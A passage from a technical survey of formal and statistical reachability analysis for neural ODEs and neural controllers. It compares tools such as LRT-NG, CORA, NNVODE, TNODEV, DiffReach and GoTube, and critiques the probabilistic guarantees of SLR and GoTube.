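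*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates the effect with an idealised pendulum, whose position and velocity rotate in the same way. The effect also appears when a tool alternates between bounding a neural controller and bounding the physical system it controls. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* reports that early methods of this kind lost precision quickly because they simply chained the two sets of bounds.

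### Lohner's moving frame

Validated integration of ODEs began in the 1960s with Ramon Moore's work on intervals. Zhang and Yap describe Lohner's approach as the most influential way of controlling the wrapping effect. Its basic idea is to let the box turn with the flow. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) writes the set as

X = x₀ + C·r + E,

where x₀ is a point, r is a box centred at 0, the columns of the matrix C are the axes of a moving coordinate frame, and E contains the accumulated errors. In the rotation example, only C changes. After eight steps it is back to its initial value, and the computed set is the original square.

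Later steps rotate and stretch the errors in E too, so Lohner's method stores them separately from the initial spread, in their own frame. The Jacobian of the flow can serve as this frame, but its columns become almost parallel if the flow stretches one direction much more than the others. Enclosing even a small round set of errors then requires a very long box. The QR version of the method prevents this by replacing the columns with perpendicular axes.

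A moving frame removes the wrapping effect for linear systems, apart from the small errors. In a nonlinear system, the Jacobian varies from state to state, so no single matrix C describes how the whole set moves. The tool has to add the difference to the errors, and this difference grows with the set.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_k consists of all points

c + a₁g₁ + … + a_k g_k, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1.

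A linear map sends a zonotope to another zonotope, which the tool computes by applying the map to the centre and each generator. Rotating the square therefore causes no wrapping. To add a box of errors, the tool appends one generator per coordinate, and later steps transform these generators along with the others.

For a nonlinear vector field f, the CORA library can approximate f by a linear function around the centre of the current set and enclose the approximation error. For a tanh neuron whose input stays within r of its central value, this error is at most 0.385r². This bound is 0.004 for r = 0.1 and 0.385 for r = 1, which is one reason small initial sets are easier to handle.

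CORA also offers polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the coefficients aᵢ. These sets can have curved sides and need not be convex, so they can follow the shape of a reachset that the flow has bent. Research on them continues, for instance in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026).

### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. An earlier example enclosed the trajectories of ẋ = x² with a Taylor model, z + z²t with an error of up to ±0.125. Because z stands for the same starting state wherever it appears, terms can cancel, which reduces the dependency problem.

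*Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) explains how to compute Taylor models by Picard iteration. The method integrates the polynomial term by term and bounds whatever the polynomial omits with an error interval. Only this interval is subject to wrapping, so the method can propagate a large initial set for a long time before the enclosure becomes loose. Jackson, Nedialkov and Neher (2007) also note the advantage of non-convex enclosures.

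COSY Infinity was the first tool to use Taylor models for continuous systems, and Flow* extended them to hybrid systems. The main disadvantage of Taylor models is the number of terms. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, and the 12-dimensional cart and pole needs one such polynomial for each coordinate. With a neural network, the tool must also approximate every activation function by a polynomial.

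### LRT-NG

CAPD and Flow* propagate a set of states, while LRT-NG (Gruenbacher et al., 2020) follows the centre of the initial ball and uses the stretching factor Λ to bound how far the other states can be from it. To enclose the deformation gradient F, LRT-NG combines Lohner's QR method with a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates f at several points per step.

The shape of the region depends on how the tool measures distance. LRT-NG uses ‖A(x − c)‖, where c is the current centre and A is a matrix. If A₀ is the matrix for the initial ball, the tool chooses

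A = A₀F⁻¹,

with F evaluated at the centre. The inverse F⁻¹ undoes the stretching by the flow, so a ball in the new metric has the same shape as the image of the initial ball under the linearised flow.

Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the volume. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to Λⁿ/det(A), where n is the dimension and Λ is the largest factor by which the matrix AFA₀⁻¹ stretches a vector. This factor is at least the nth root of the determinant, so

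Λⁿ/det(A) ≥ det(F)/det(A₀).

The right-hand side does not depend on A, so no choice of metric can improve on it. If A = A₀F⁻¹, then AFA₀⁻¹ is the identity, so Λ = 1 and the two sides are equal.

The proof uses only the value of F at the centre, but the enclosure must cover all starting states. Suppose the flow multiplies the first coordinate by a factor between 9 and 11 and the second by a factor between 0.05 and 0.15. With ordinary distance, Λ is 11, and the enclosure is a disc of radius 11δ₀, where δ₀ is the initial radius. The new metric divides the two factors by their central values, 10 and 0.1, which leaves ranges of 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.5 to 1.5. Λ is now 1.5, and the enclosure is an ellipse with semi-axes of 15δ₀ and 0.15δ₀.

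The ellipse has about one fifty-fourth of the disc's area but is longer than the disc. Their intersection extends at most 11δ₀ along the ellipse's long axis and 0.15δ₀ along its short axis. In the next step, LRT-NG bounds the Jacobian of f over a box around this intersection. A smaller box gives a tighter bound on F, which also tightens the enclosures in later steps.

The position of the centre is also uncertain, since the tool can only enclose its trajectory. LRT, the predecessor of LRT-NG, carried a box around the centre from step to step, which caused wrapping. LRT-NG restarts each step from the midpoint of the box and adds a bound σ on the distance to the true centre to the radius:

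δ = Λδ₀ + σ, with σ_new = λσ_old + ε.

Here λ is the stretching factor for one step near the centre, and ε is the error from that step. For the rotation, λ is 1, so a thousand steps with an error of 10⁻⁹ each add only 10⁻⁶ to the radius. Upright boxes could multiply earlier errors by up to 535 in every turn.

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared LRT-NG with CAPD, Flow* and LRT on nine benchmarks. LRT-NG had the smallest average volume on six, and Flow* with a fourth-order expansion had the smallest on the other three. On a cart and pole with a linear controller, the average volume was 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for LRT-NG and 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for CAPD, so CAPD's enclosure was about eight times as wide in a typical direction. LRT-NG was moderately faster than Flow*, but CAPD was much faster than both.

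The size of the initial set could reverse the ranking. On a model of a heart cell with an initial radius of 0.0001, LRT-NG was the tightest. With a radius of 0.001, its enclosure blew up first, followed by CAPD's, while Flow* stayed tight until the test ended at time 10. A single stretching factor is a poor description when F varies a lot over the initial ball, whereas a polynomial can represent some of that variation.

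Two of the benchmarks had neural controllers. With a neural ODE as the controller, only LRT-NG reached time 1. With a liquid time-constant network, a related continuous-time model, LRT-NG reached time 0.57, while Flow* failed before 0.29 and CAPD before 0.33. These horizons are short, but reaching time 1 with steps of 10⁻⁵ takes 100,000 steps. Gruenbacher and colleagues did not test CORA.

Other deterministic tools soon reached later times. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested what appears to be the same cart and pole with a neural ODE controller, using the same initial radius. Their tool, NNVODE, took about 14 minutes to reach time 2, and the general library JuliaReach took 36 seconds.

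### Star sets and zonotopes in NNVODE and NNV 2.0

NNVODE handles general neural ODEs, so it needs sets that can pass through ordinary layers as well as differential equations. For ordinary layers it uses star sets, which have the form

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

The variables in the vector α satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d, and the matrix V maps them to states. A linear layer changes only c and V, so the tool can compute the layer's output exactly.

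ReLU layers require more work. If a neuron's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output y is 0 for negative inputs and x for positive ones. The exact method splits the star set into these two cases, which can double the number of sets at every such neuron. The approximate method keeps one set, adds y as a new variable and imposes three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The star set's constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. The smallest zonotope that contains the graph has twice the area, because a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. Star sets are therefore often tighter in ordinary layers. For tanh and sigmoid layers, NNVODE has only an approximate method.

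If an ODE block's vector field is linear, NNVODE passes the star set through the block exactly, apart from numerical error. If the field is nonlinear, NNVODE uses CORA's zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes. Converting a zonotope to a star set is exact, because a zonotope is a star set whose coefficients only have to satisfy −1 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1. The reverse conversion generally loses precision, because most star sets are not zonotopes.

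Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the options for nonlinear fields on three models of a damped oscillator, two of which had extra dimensions. The table gives computing times in seconds, with a limit of two hours:

| Method | No extra dimensions | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, fixed settings | 34 | 146 | 441 |
| Zonotopes, adaptive settings | 575 | 4,205 | over limit |
| Polynomial zonotopes, fixed settings | 202 | 1,574 | over limit |
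| Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive settings | 654 | 3,441 | over limit |

Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest enclosures, but all four methods gave similar results. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore used ordinary zonotopes with fixed settings in the rest of their tests. Even this method took 13 times as long with two extra dimensions as with none.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared NNVODE with other tools. They tried only three to five settings per tool and note that they are not experts in all of them, so small differences in the results mean little. Flow* was the fastest on the linear spiral, at about 4 seconds, but exceeded the time limit on every nonlinear neural ODE. NNVODE and JuliaReach took similar times on the nonlinear spiral. On the five-dimensional network with a fixed point (FPA), NNVODE took 7.5 seconds to reach time 10 and JuliaReach took 28.4. JuliaReach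 was more than 20 times faster on the cart and pole, and its enclosures were smaller on every benchmark except the linear spiral.

NNV 2.0 uses the same combination of star sets and CORA's zonotopes, so its enclosure for a nonlinear ODE block is only as tight as the one CORA computes under NNV 2.0's settings.

### Mixed monotonicity

TNODEV uses a method that needs much less computation but returns only boxes. It builds on monotone systems, in which a trajectory that starts at or above another in every coordinate stays at or above it. For such a system, the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the initial box give the smallest box around the reachset. A system is monotone if increasing one coordinate never reduces the velocity of another, a condition most networks don't meet.

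Continuous-time mixed monotonicity gets around this by constructing a monotone system with twice as many dimensions. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, adapted the method from dynamical systems to ordinary neural networks with any Lipschitz activation function. For neural ODEs, Sayed and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Enclose the whole reachtube in a coarse box, and use interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the Jacobian of f over that box. TNODEV uses CORA to compute the coarse tube.

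2. Construct a decomposition function g(x, x̂) that equals f(x) when x̂ = x. Each component of g must not decrease when another coordinate of x increases, and must not increase when any coordinate of x̂ does.

3. Simulate the system ẋ = g(x, x̂) and dx̂/dt = g(x̂, x), with x starting at the lowest corner of the initial box and x̂ at the highest. At time T, x and x̂ are the lowest and highest corners of a box that contains the reachset.

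The Jacobian bounds from step 1 determine how to build g. If component fᵢ always increases with xⱼ, g uses that coordinate from x, and if fᵢ always decreases with xⱼ, g uses it from x̂. If the sign of the slope can change, g includes a correction. Suppose the slope of fᵢ in xⱼ lies between −0.3 and 1. Adding 0.3(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) to fᵢ raises the slope in xⱼ to between 0 and 1.3 and gives a slope of −0.3 in x̂ⱼ. The correction is zero when x̂ = x, but otherwise makes the box grow faster. A tighter coarse tube can reduce the correction or make it unnecessary.

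In the two-neuron spiral, the signs never change. An increase in x₂ always reduces the velocity of x₁, and an increase in x₁ always increases the velocity of x₂. If (a₁, a₂) is the lowest corner of the box and (b₁, b₂) the highest, the doubled system is

ȧ₁ = −tanh(a₁) − 2 tanh(b₂)

ȧ₂ = 2 tanh(a₁) − tanh(a₂)

ḃ₁ = −tanh(b₁) − 2 tanh(a₂)

ḃ₂ = 2 tanh(b₁) − tanh(b₂)

Suppose the initial box extends 0.1 from the origin in each direction. By symmetry, all four sides stay at the same distance r from the origin, and the equations reduce to ṙ = tanh(r), so r grows to 0.69 by time 2. The actual trajectories spiral inwards and are within about 0.02 of the origin by then, so the box is more than 30 times as wide as necessary. The excess comes from the wrapping effect, since the method in effect puts a new upright box around the set at every instant.

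The guarantee in step 3 assumes an exact solution of the doubled system. TNODEV uses an ordinary numerical solver, and the three steps do not bound the solver's error.

### Speed against tightness

In the earlier table, TNODEV was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA on the nonlinear spiral, but its enclosure was 4 times as wide as NNV 2.0's and 4.3 times as wide as CORA's. On FPA, TNODEV was again the fastest, and the widths differed much less.

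NNV 2.0 relies on CORA for nonlinear ODEs, so comparing the two tools gives little evidence about how star sets compare with zonotopes. NNV 2.0 was about six times faster than CORA on both benchmarks, probably because it ran CORA's algorithms with different settings. Different settings might also have changed TNODEV's lead.

Sayed and colleagues list the Jacobian bounds, the construction of the decomposition function and the simulation as the computation needed for one enclosure, but not the coarse tube that CORA computes beforehand. If the reported times leave out the time for that tube, the speed advantage is smaller than it appears.

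A fast but loose method can still be the better choice if its enclosure is tight enough to prove the property, or if the tool has time to repeat the computation on smaller pieces of the initial set. TNODEV takes the second approach. Over long horizons with strong rotation, however, the width of a box can grow exponentially, and the number of pieces needed to compensate grows with it.

### Joining Taylor models to linear bounds on networks

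Recent work combines reachability with efficient methods for verifying ordinary neural networks. CROWN, one of the most widely used of these methods, bounds a network's output from below and above by linear functions of its input. It replaces each activation function with linear bounds and works backwards from the output, which often gives tighter bounds than pushing a set forwards through the layers.

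Earlier tools such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach combined Taylor models with methods of this kind. According to Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, such tools typically converted the Taylor model to intervals before passing it to the network verifier. This conversion discards the relation between the network's output and the state.

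In the system ẋ = x + u, the controller u = −2 tanh(x) has to bring the state back to 0. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, u lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the tool keeps only these two intervals, it can only bound the velocity between −0.3 and 0.3, so it can't rule out that the state is moving away from 0. But u is also within 0.001 of −2x, so the velocity is within 0.001 of −x, and the state moves inwards at both ends of the interval.

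Shen and Chou's DiffReach preserves this relation by requiring CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. The result is a linear function plus an interval, which is already a Taylor model. The same conversion works when the controller, the vector field or both are neural networks.

In each time step, DiffReach picks a candidate interval for the error of its polynomial and checks it with one round of substitution, as in the earlier example of ẋ = x². It restricts the polynomials to linear terms and, optionally, products of a linear term with time. In n dimensions, describing the set then takes a fixed number of values, about n², so a graphics processor can handle many initial sets at once. On a model of six coupled quadcopters with 72 dimensions, computing the enclosure took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadcopter with 12 dimensions. In the position coordinates,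 the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 simulated trajectories covered. The simulations may have missed some reachable states, so the true excess may be smaller.

Shen and Chou also compared DiffReach with immrax, a tool based on intervals and mixed monotonicity, on the physical equations of a quadcopter. Immrax was slightly faster, but its enclosures were much looser, and in some tests up to 95% of them became infinite because of numerical overflow. The quadcopter model is not a neural ODE, but boxes had the same weakness there as on the spiral.

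The computation is also differentiable, so the tool can calculate how the size of the enclosure changes with the network's weights. Training can therefore penalise large enclosures along with prediction errors. Shen and Chou trained vector fields and controllers in this way for a quadcopter and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The resulting models had much tighter enclosures than ordinarily trained ones and were only slightly less accurate. This kind of training changes the model instead of the verifier, so it cannot help to verify an already trained network as it is.

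Long horizons remain difficult. For a quadcopter with a neural controller, the median volume of DiffReach's enclosures was 1.9 times that of the simulated region over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting each initial set into eight parts reduced the ratio for the long horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

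## Computing an enclosure that holds with a stated probability

Statistical tools compute the enclosure at each time directly from simulated trajectories, which avoids the build-up of error bounds in deterministic methods. Simulations cannot cover every starting state, so the enclosure comes with a confidence level, such as 99%, instead of certainty. This level depends on what is random and on how the algorithm calculates it.

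### The radius as a maximum

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) is the method that Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper on stochastic guarantees. It encloses the reachset at time t in a ball around χ_t(c), where c is the centre of the initial ball. The smallest radius that works is

m* = max d(x), with d(x) = ‖χ_t(x) − χ_t(c)‖,

taken over all starting states x in the initial ball. The farthest state starts on the surface of that ball, so SLR searches only this sphere. (It measures distance in LRT-NG's metric, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid in ordinary coordinates.)

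SLR simulates trajectories from random points on the sphere and records the largest distance it finds, m̄. This can't exceed m* and is usually a little smaller, in which case a ball of radius m̄ leaves out some reachable states. SLR therefore multiplies m̄ by a tolerance μ above 1, such as 1.1. The enlarged ball contains the reachset exactly when μm̄ ≥ m*, and its radius is at most μ times the smallest possible radius. In 12 dimensions, multiplying the radius by 1.1 multiplies the volume by about 3.1.

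The printed algorithm returns m̄ as the radius, although the theorem covers only μm̄. This is probably a mistake, because the text uses μm̄ elsewhere.

### Safe caps around the samples

A bound on stretching extends what one simulation shows to the starting states around it. Suppose λ is a stretching factor for a region around the sample x, meaning that the norm of the deformation gradient F is at most λ there. If y is another starting state in the region, the two trajectories end at most λ‖x − y‖ apart, so their distances from the centre's trajectory differ by at most that much:

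d(y) ≤ d(x) + λ‖x − y‖.

The right-hand side stays at or below μm̄ as long as y is within

r = (μm̄ − d(x)) / λ

of x. The part of the sphere within distance r of x is a safe cap, since no trajectory from it can leave the ball of radius μm̄. For example, let m̄ = 0.5, μ = 1.1 and λ = 4. A sample with d(x) = 0.35 then has a cap of radius 0.05. If a later sample raises m̄ to 0.6, the same cap grows to 0.0775.

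A larger m̄ enlarges every cap, so SLR searches for large distances early. When a sample falls outside all existing caps, SLR runs gradient ascent on d from that sample to a local maximum, using a gradient calculated from F.

The region used to compute λ has to contain the cap, but the size of the cap depends on λ. SLR starts with a λ for the whole initial ball, computes the cap, and then repeats the calculation on a smaller region that still contains the cap. The caps are certain to be safe because interval arithmetic gives the bound on F each time, and only the choice of samples is random.

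### How many samples are enough

The ball of radius μm̄ is large enough if some cap contains the starting state x* of the farthest trajectory. Nobody knows where x* is, but it is a fixed point on the sphere, and a random sample lands within r of it with a probability p equal to the cap's share of the sphere's area. If every cap has at least radius r, the probability that N independent samples all miss is at most (1 − p)^N. This is no more than the permitted error γ if

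N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − p).

To bound p from below, Gruenbacher and colleagues replace the curved cap by the flat disc beneath it. The disc has radius ρ = r√(1 − r²/4δ₀²), where δ₀ is the radius of the initial ball, and its area is smaller than the cap's. In n dimensions this gives

p ≥ Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2)) · (ρ/δ₀)^(n−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions the formula reduces to ρ/(πδ₀). For ρ = δ₀/10 and a confidence of 99%, the bound is 143 samples in two dimensions, 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in ten, and 3.9 × 10¹² in the 12 dimensions of the cart and pole with a neural ODE controller.

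A tenth of δ₀ is also the largest cap radius that can be guaranteed for μ = 1.1. No sample has a distance above m̄, so every cap has radius at least (μ − 1)m̄/λ. Since m̄ is at most λδ₀, this minimum is at most (μ − 1)δ₀.

Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra samples, because N grows only with the logarithm of γ: going from 99% to 99.99% doubles it. A larger tolerance μ reduces the number of samples needed, so Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest starting with a large μ and reducing it only if the enclosure touches an unsafe state. But each reduction adds another chance of error, and the stated confidence does not account for repeated attempts.

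### Why SLR was too slow

The 2020 paper presents SLR as scalable to large, real-life neural ODEs, but it contains no experiments. When Gruenbacher and colleagues implemented SLR for the GoTube paper, it was too slow even for the simple car model. They attribute this to the interval arithmetic, the gradient searches and the large number of trajectories.

Bounding F with interval arithmetic brings back the wrapping effect that SLR was meant to avoid, so the bound can become very loose over long horizons. A loose bound makes the enclosure too large in LRT-NG, while in SLR it makes the caps too small, so the algorithm needs more samples. If λ is ten times too large, the cap radius shrinks to a tenth, and in 12 dimensions the sample bound rises by a factor of about 10¹¹. This fits the observation in the GoTube paper that SLR's running time blows up but the size of its enclosure does not.

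### What GoTube changes

GoTube drops the interval arithmetic and the gradient searches. It simulates large batches of samples in parallel on a graphics processor and carries them forward from one time stamp to the next. For each sample x, it also solves the variational equation for F(t, x), whose norm λ_x = ‖F(t, x)‖ is the local stretching factor.

This number applies only at x, and a cap needs a bound for all the states around it. GoTube therefore estimates a number Δλ that limits how quickly the stretching factor changes from one starting state to another. At distance r from x, the stretching factor is then at most λ_x + Δλ·r, and the cap radius is the positive solution of

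λ_x r + Δλ r² = μm̄ − d(x).

With λ_x = 2, Δλ = 5 and a right-hand side of 0.3, the radius is about 0.116. If the stretching factor were constant, the radius would be 0.15.

To estimate Δλ, GoTube draws m random pairs of starting states, calculates |λ_a − λ_b|/‖a − b‖ for each pair (a, b), and keeps the largest value. It repeats this process many times and fits a standard probability distribution for maxima to the largest values. It then lowers the fitted curve by two margins, one for the fitting error and one for the limited number of repetitions, and reads Δλ from the upper end of the lowered curve.

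When the caps give the desired confidence, GoTube returns a ball of radius μm̄. It computes each ball from simulated trajectories, not from the previous ball, so over-approximation does not build up over time.

### GoTube's experiments

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with LRT, LRT-NG, CAPD and Flow*, allowing one hour per run. In two benchmarks, a cart and pole was controlled by a continuous-time recurrent network (a type of neural ODE) or a liquid time-constant network. GoTube reached a time horizon of 10 seconds on both, while the other four tools' enclosures blew up before then. The table compares average volumes for GoTube and LRT-NG, the best of the other tools on the benchmarks shown. GoTube used μ = 1.1, with a confidence of 95% for the cart and pole and 99% for the robot arm.

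| Benchmark | Period | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, recurrent network | 0–1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Cart and pole, recurrent network | 0–10 s | blew up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Cart and pole, liquid network | 0–0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Cart and pole, liquid network | 0–10 s | blew up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Robot arm, initial radius 0.005 | 0–3.5 s | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
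| Robot arm, initial radius 0.005 | 10–40 s | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Robot arm, initial radius 0.05 | 0–2.5 s | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

GoTube has the advantage for long horizons and large initial sets. For short horizons and small sets, LRT-NG computed tighter enclosures on the robot arm and on a model of a heart cell, and its enclosures are certain to hold. The comparison also leaves out the deterministic tools CORA and JuliaReach.

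GoTube also handled a recurrent network with 16 dimensions, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required still grows exponentially with the dimension, and that the number of samples becomes very large when the error probability is very small or μ is very close to 1.

These tests measure only volume, which cannot show that an enclosure is too small. GoTube's radius is always 1.1 times the largest simulated distance, so the ball would look tight even if the samples had missed the farthest state by a wide margin. The confidence level hardly affects the size. On the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction, the volume was 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ at both 90% and 99%. The claim that the enclosures hold as often as stated therefore rests entirely on the theory.

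### How the sample count stays feasible

With caps of a tenth of the initial radius, the cart and pole would need 3.9 × 10¹² samples, far more than a graphics processor can simulate in an hour. GoTube finishes because it credits each sample with its actual cap, which can be much larger than the guaranteed minimum. In the appendix to the December 2021 preprint, Gruenbacher and colleagues calculate the probability that some cap contains x* as

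1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N),

where p_i is the share of the sphere that the cap of sample i covers. The same formula appears in the SLR paper.

Caps are large where d(x) is small, and d is largest at x*, so the large caps tend to be far from x*. The formula would be correct if a cap's size were independent of its position, but because of this dependence it overstates the chance that one of these large caps contains x*. The sample bound in the previous sections avoids this error by using the same minimum radius for every cap.

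A linear flow in ten dimensions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the initial ball has radius 1, and the flow multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and shrinks the others almost to zero. Then d(x) is 100|x₁| and m* is 100. The stretching factor is 100 everywhere, so Δλ is 0 and every cap is safe. With μ = 1.1, the final ball is large enough only if some sample has |x₁| of at least 0.909. About 0.011% of the sphere qualifies, so reaching a true confidence of 99% takes about 44,000 samples.

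Most points on a ten-dimensional sphere have a small first coordinate, which gives them small distances and large caps. The product formula therefore reaches 99% after roughly 600 samples, but the actual chance of success by then is about 6%. The farthest sample is typically at a distance of about 84, so the ball's radius is about 93, but it needs to be 100.

Large batches reduce the problem but don't solve it. In one example in the instructions for GoTube's code, Gruenbacher and colleagues use a batch of 10,000 samples, which would raise the chance of success here to 65%. SLR uses the same formula but would do better on this flow, because a gradient search from almost any sample leads straight to the maximum.

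### What GoTube's theorem covers

The estimate of Δλ also limits the guarantee, because it describes random pairs of starting states, but the preprint's proof applies it to x*, which is not a random point. If a flow stretches strongly only in a band covering a millionth of the sphere, the random pairs will almost certainly miss the band, which interval arithmetic would include, and Δλ will be too small where the farthest trajectories start.

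The two versions of Gruenbacher and colleagues' paper also define m* differently. In the preprint, it is the maximum over the whole initial ball, while in the AAAI 2022 version it is the maximum over m points of the ball. If these could be any points, one of them could be x*, and the two definitions would be equivalent. An estimate from random pairs can support the theorem only if the m points are random too.

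For random points, however, caps are unnecessary. Suppose 20,000 random starting states have been simulated and m new ones follow. Each of these states is equally likely to be the farthest, so the chance that a new one is the farthest is m/(20,000 + m), which is at most 1% for up to 202 new states. The sample maximum alone therefore bounds about 200 further random trajectories with 99% confidence, in any dimension and without a Lipschitz bound.

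Even for random pairs, the estimate needs a lot of data. The theorem divides the permitted error among several conditions. At 99% confidence, the margin for the limited number of repetitions must be below about 0.25%, which requires about 475,000 independent repetitions, each with m pairs of starting states. The number falls to about 13,000 at 95% confidence and about 2,700 at 90%. Gruenbacher and colleagues report 20,000 samples for their 99% tube on the simple car model, enough for at most 10,000 separate pairs. Unless they drew more samples for the estimate, they must have used the same points in several pairs, which violates the proof's requirement that the repetitions be independent.

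### One time step or the whole tube

Both algorithms calculate their confidence separately for each time stamp. The same confidence does not automatically hold for the whole tube, because a tube fails if any one of its enclosures fails. With 100 time stamps at 99% each, the chance that all enclosures hold is about 37% if the failures are independent, and otherwise could in principle be zero. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues incorrectly infer that the confidence holds for the whole tube because the tube is a series of reachset enclosures.

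The union bound applies in every case and limits the probability that at least one enclosure fails to the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Guaranteeing 99% confidence for a tube with 100 time stamps this way therefore requires 99.99% at each. The code's cart-pole example has 50 time stamps and permits a 5% failure probability at each. These add up to 250%, so the bound gives no guarantee for the tube as a whole. An overall confidence of 95% would require 99.9% at each time stamp.

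GoTube uses the same samples at successive time stamps, so its failures probably tend to occur together. That would make the tube more reliable than if the failures were independent, but the theorem does not quantify the effect.

Raising the probability from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of samples needed for SLR's caps. The number of repetitions needed for GoTube's estimate of Δλ grows much faster, roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, and reaches about 8.5 billion at 99.99%. The guarantee still applies only at the time stamps and assumes that the solver's trajectories are exact.

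### Probability over starting states

SLR and GoTube are meant to enclose the trajectories from every starting state, and the probability describes how often their random search succeeds. Other methods treat the starting state as random and allow the enclosure to leave out a small share of trajectories.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, need only recorded trajectories, not the system's equations. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Since the network has seen only reachable states, it usually reconstructs them well and other states badly. The computed set consists of all states whose reconstruction error is below a threshold calibrated on separate trajectories.

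The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new random trajectory lies outside the computed set with probability at most α at each of K time steps. Huang and colleagues allow an error of δ/K at each step, so by the union bound the confidence applies to all K steps together. In their experiments, α was 0.1% and δ was 20%. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, because a poor network requires a higher threshold, which makes the set larger.

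The number of calibration trajectories needed does not depend on the dimension. If the true miss rate is above α, the probability that none of N trajectories falls outside a set chosen in advance is less than (1 − α)^N. For α = 0.1%, δ = 20% and 100 time steps, about 6,200 trajectories are enough. Huang and colleagues applied the method to a chemical reaction model with 8,192 dimensions, and the observed miss rate stayed below the bound. They did not test a neural ODE, but the method would work for one, since a neural ODE can be simulated as many times as necessary.

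This guarantee takes much less computation because it does not have to cover the worst case. In the ten-dimensional example, if starting states are spread evenly over the sphere, a ball of radius 85 contains more than 99.9% of the reached states, although the farthest are at radius 100. In the vehicle example with an obstacle at height 10, only 0.005% of the starting points lead to a collision. A computed set could leave out all the colliding trajectories and still satisfy α = 0.1%.

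Huang and colleagues also bound the volume of reachable states that the set can miss. The missed volume is at most α times the volume of the initial set if starting states are uniformly distributed, there are no outside inputs, and the flow does not increase volume. The bound does not restrict where the missed states are, and even a very small missed volume can contain an unsafe state.

### Use in safety-critical systems

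Opinions differ on whether probabilistic guarantees are good enough where a failure could injure someone. Sayed and colleagues consider them suitable for runtime monitoring and statistical assurance, but insist that for safety-critical systems there must be no chance of missing an unsafe trajectory. Neubauer (2023) takes the opposite view in *Robustness analysis of continuous-depth neural networks*, a dissertation on LRT-NG, SLR and GoTube. Its main question is how to make neural controllers trustworthy enough for safety-critical use, and it presents statistical verification and deterministic enclosures as two complementary answers.

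Sayed and colleagues' standard is very strict. Their own tool, TNODEV, does not bound its solver's error, so its verdicts could also be wrong. A deterministic tool whose enclosure grows uncontrollably after one second also provides no evidence about the system's behavior in the tenth second.

Repeating a random search can make it as reliable as needed. If one run finds a large enough ball with probability 99%, the largest ball from five independent runs is too small with probability 10⁻¹⁰. That figure holds only if the 99% is correct. In the ten-dimensional example, where the formula gives 99% but the true probability is 6%, five runs would still fail 73% of the time.

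The kind of probability also affects how a guarantee can fail after deployment. If GoTube's random search misses an unsafe trajectory, the verdict is wrong for as long as the model is in use, and the vehicle will crash whenever it starts from a state that leads to that trajectory. With a guarantee over starting states, the risk recurs on every run. At a miss rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 trajectories in a million runs can leave the computed set, though not all of them need be unsafe. This kind of guarantee also assumes that starting states in operation follow the same distribution as the calibration data. An attacker who chooses a classifier's input violates this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover adversarial examples.

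## From an enclosure to a verdict

A verifier checks a model by comparing an enclosure with a stated property. If the enclosure is too loose to determine whether the property holds, the verifier can split the initial set into smaller pieces and try again, as TNODEV does for neural ODEs.

### Specifications

A specification consists of an initial set and a property that every trajectory from that set must satisfy. The property can be as simple as ending in a safe box. For the 12-dimensional cart and pole, Sayed and colleagues start from a cube that extends 0.0001 in each direction around a state with the pole slightly tilted. Their safe box allows cart positions from −0.015 to 0.015 and pole angles from −0.015 to 0.020, and limits the other ten coordinates. If the enclosure is a box too, checking that it lies inside the safe box takes 24 comparisons, two for each coordinate.

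Other properties relate several coordinates to each other. The adaptive cruise controller has to keep the gap between the cars above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, which means

x_lead − x_rear − 1.4 v_rear ≥ 10.

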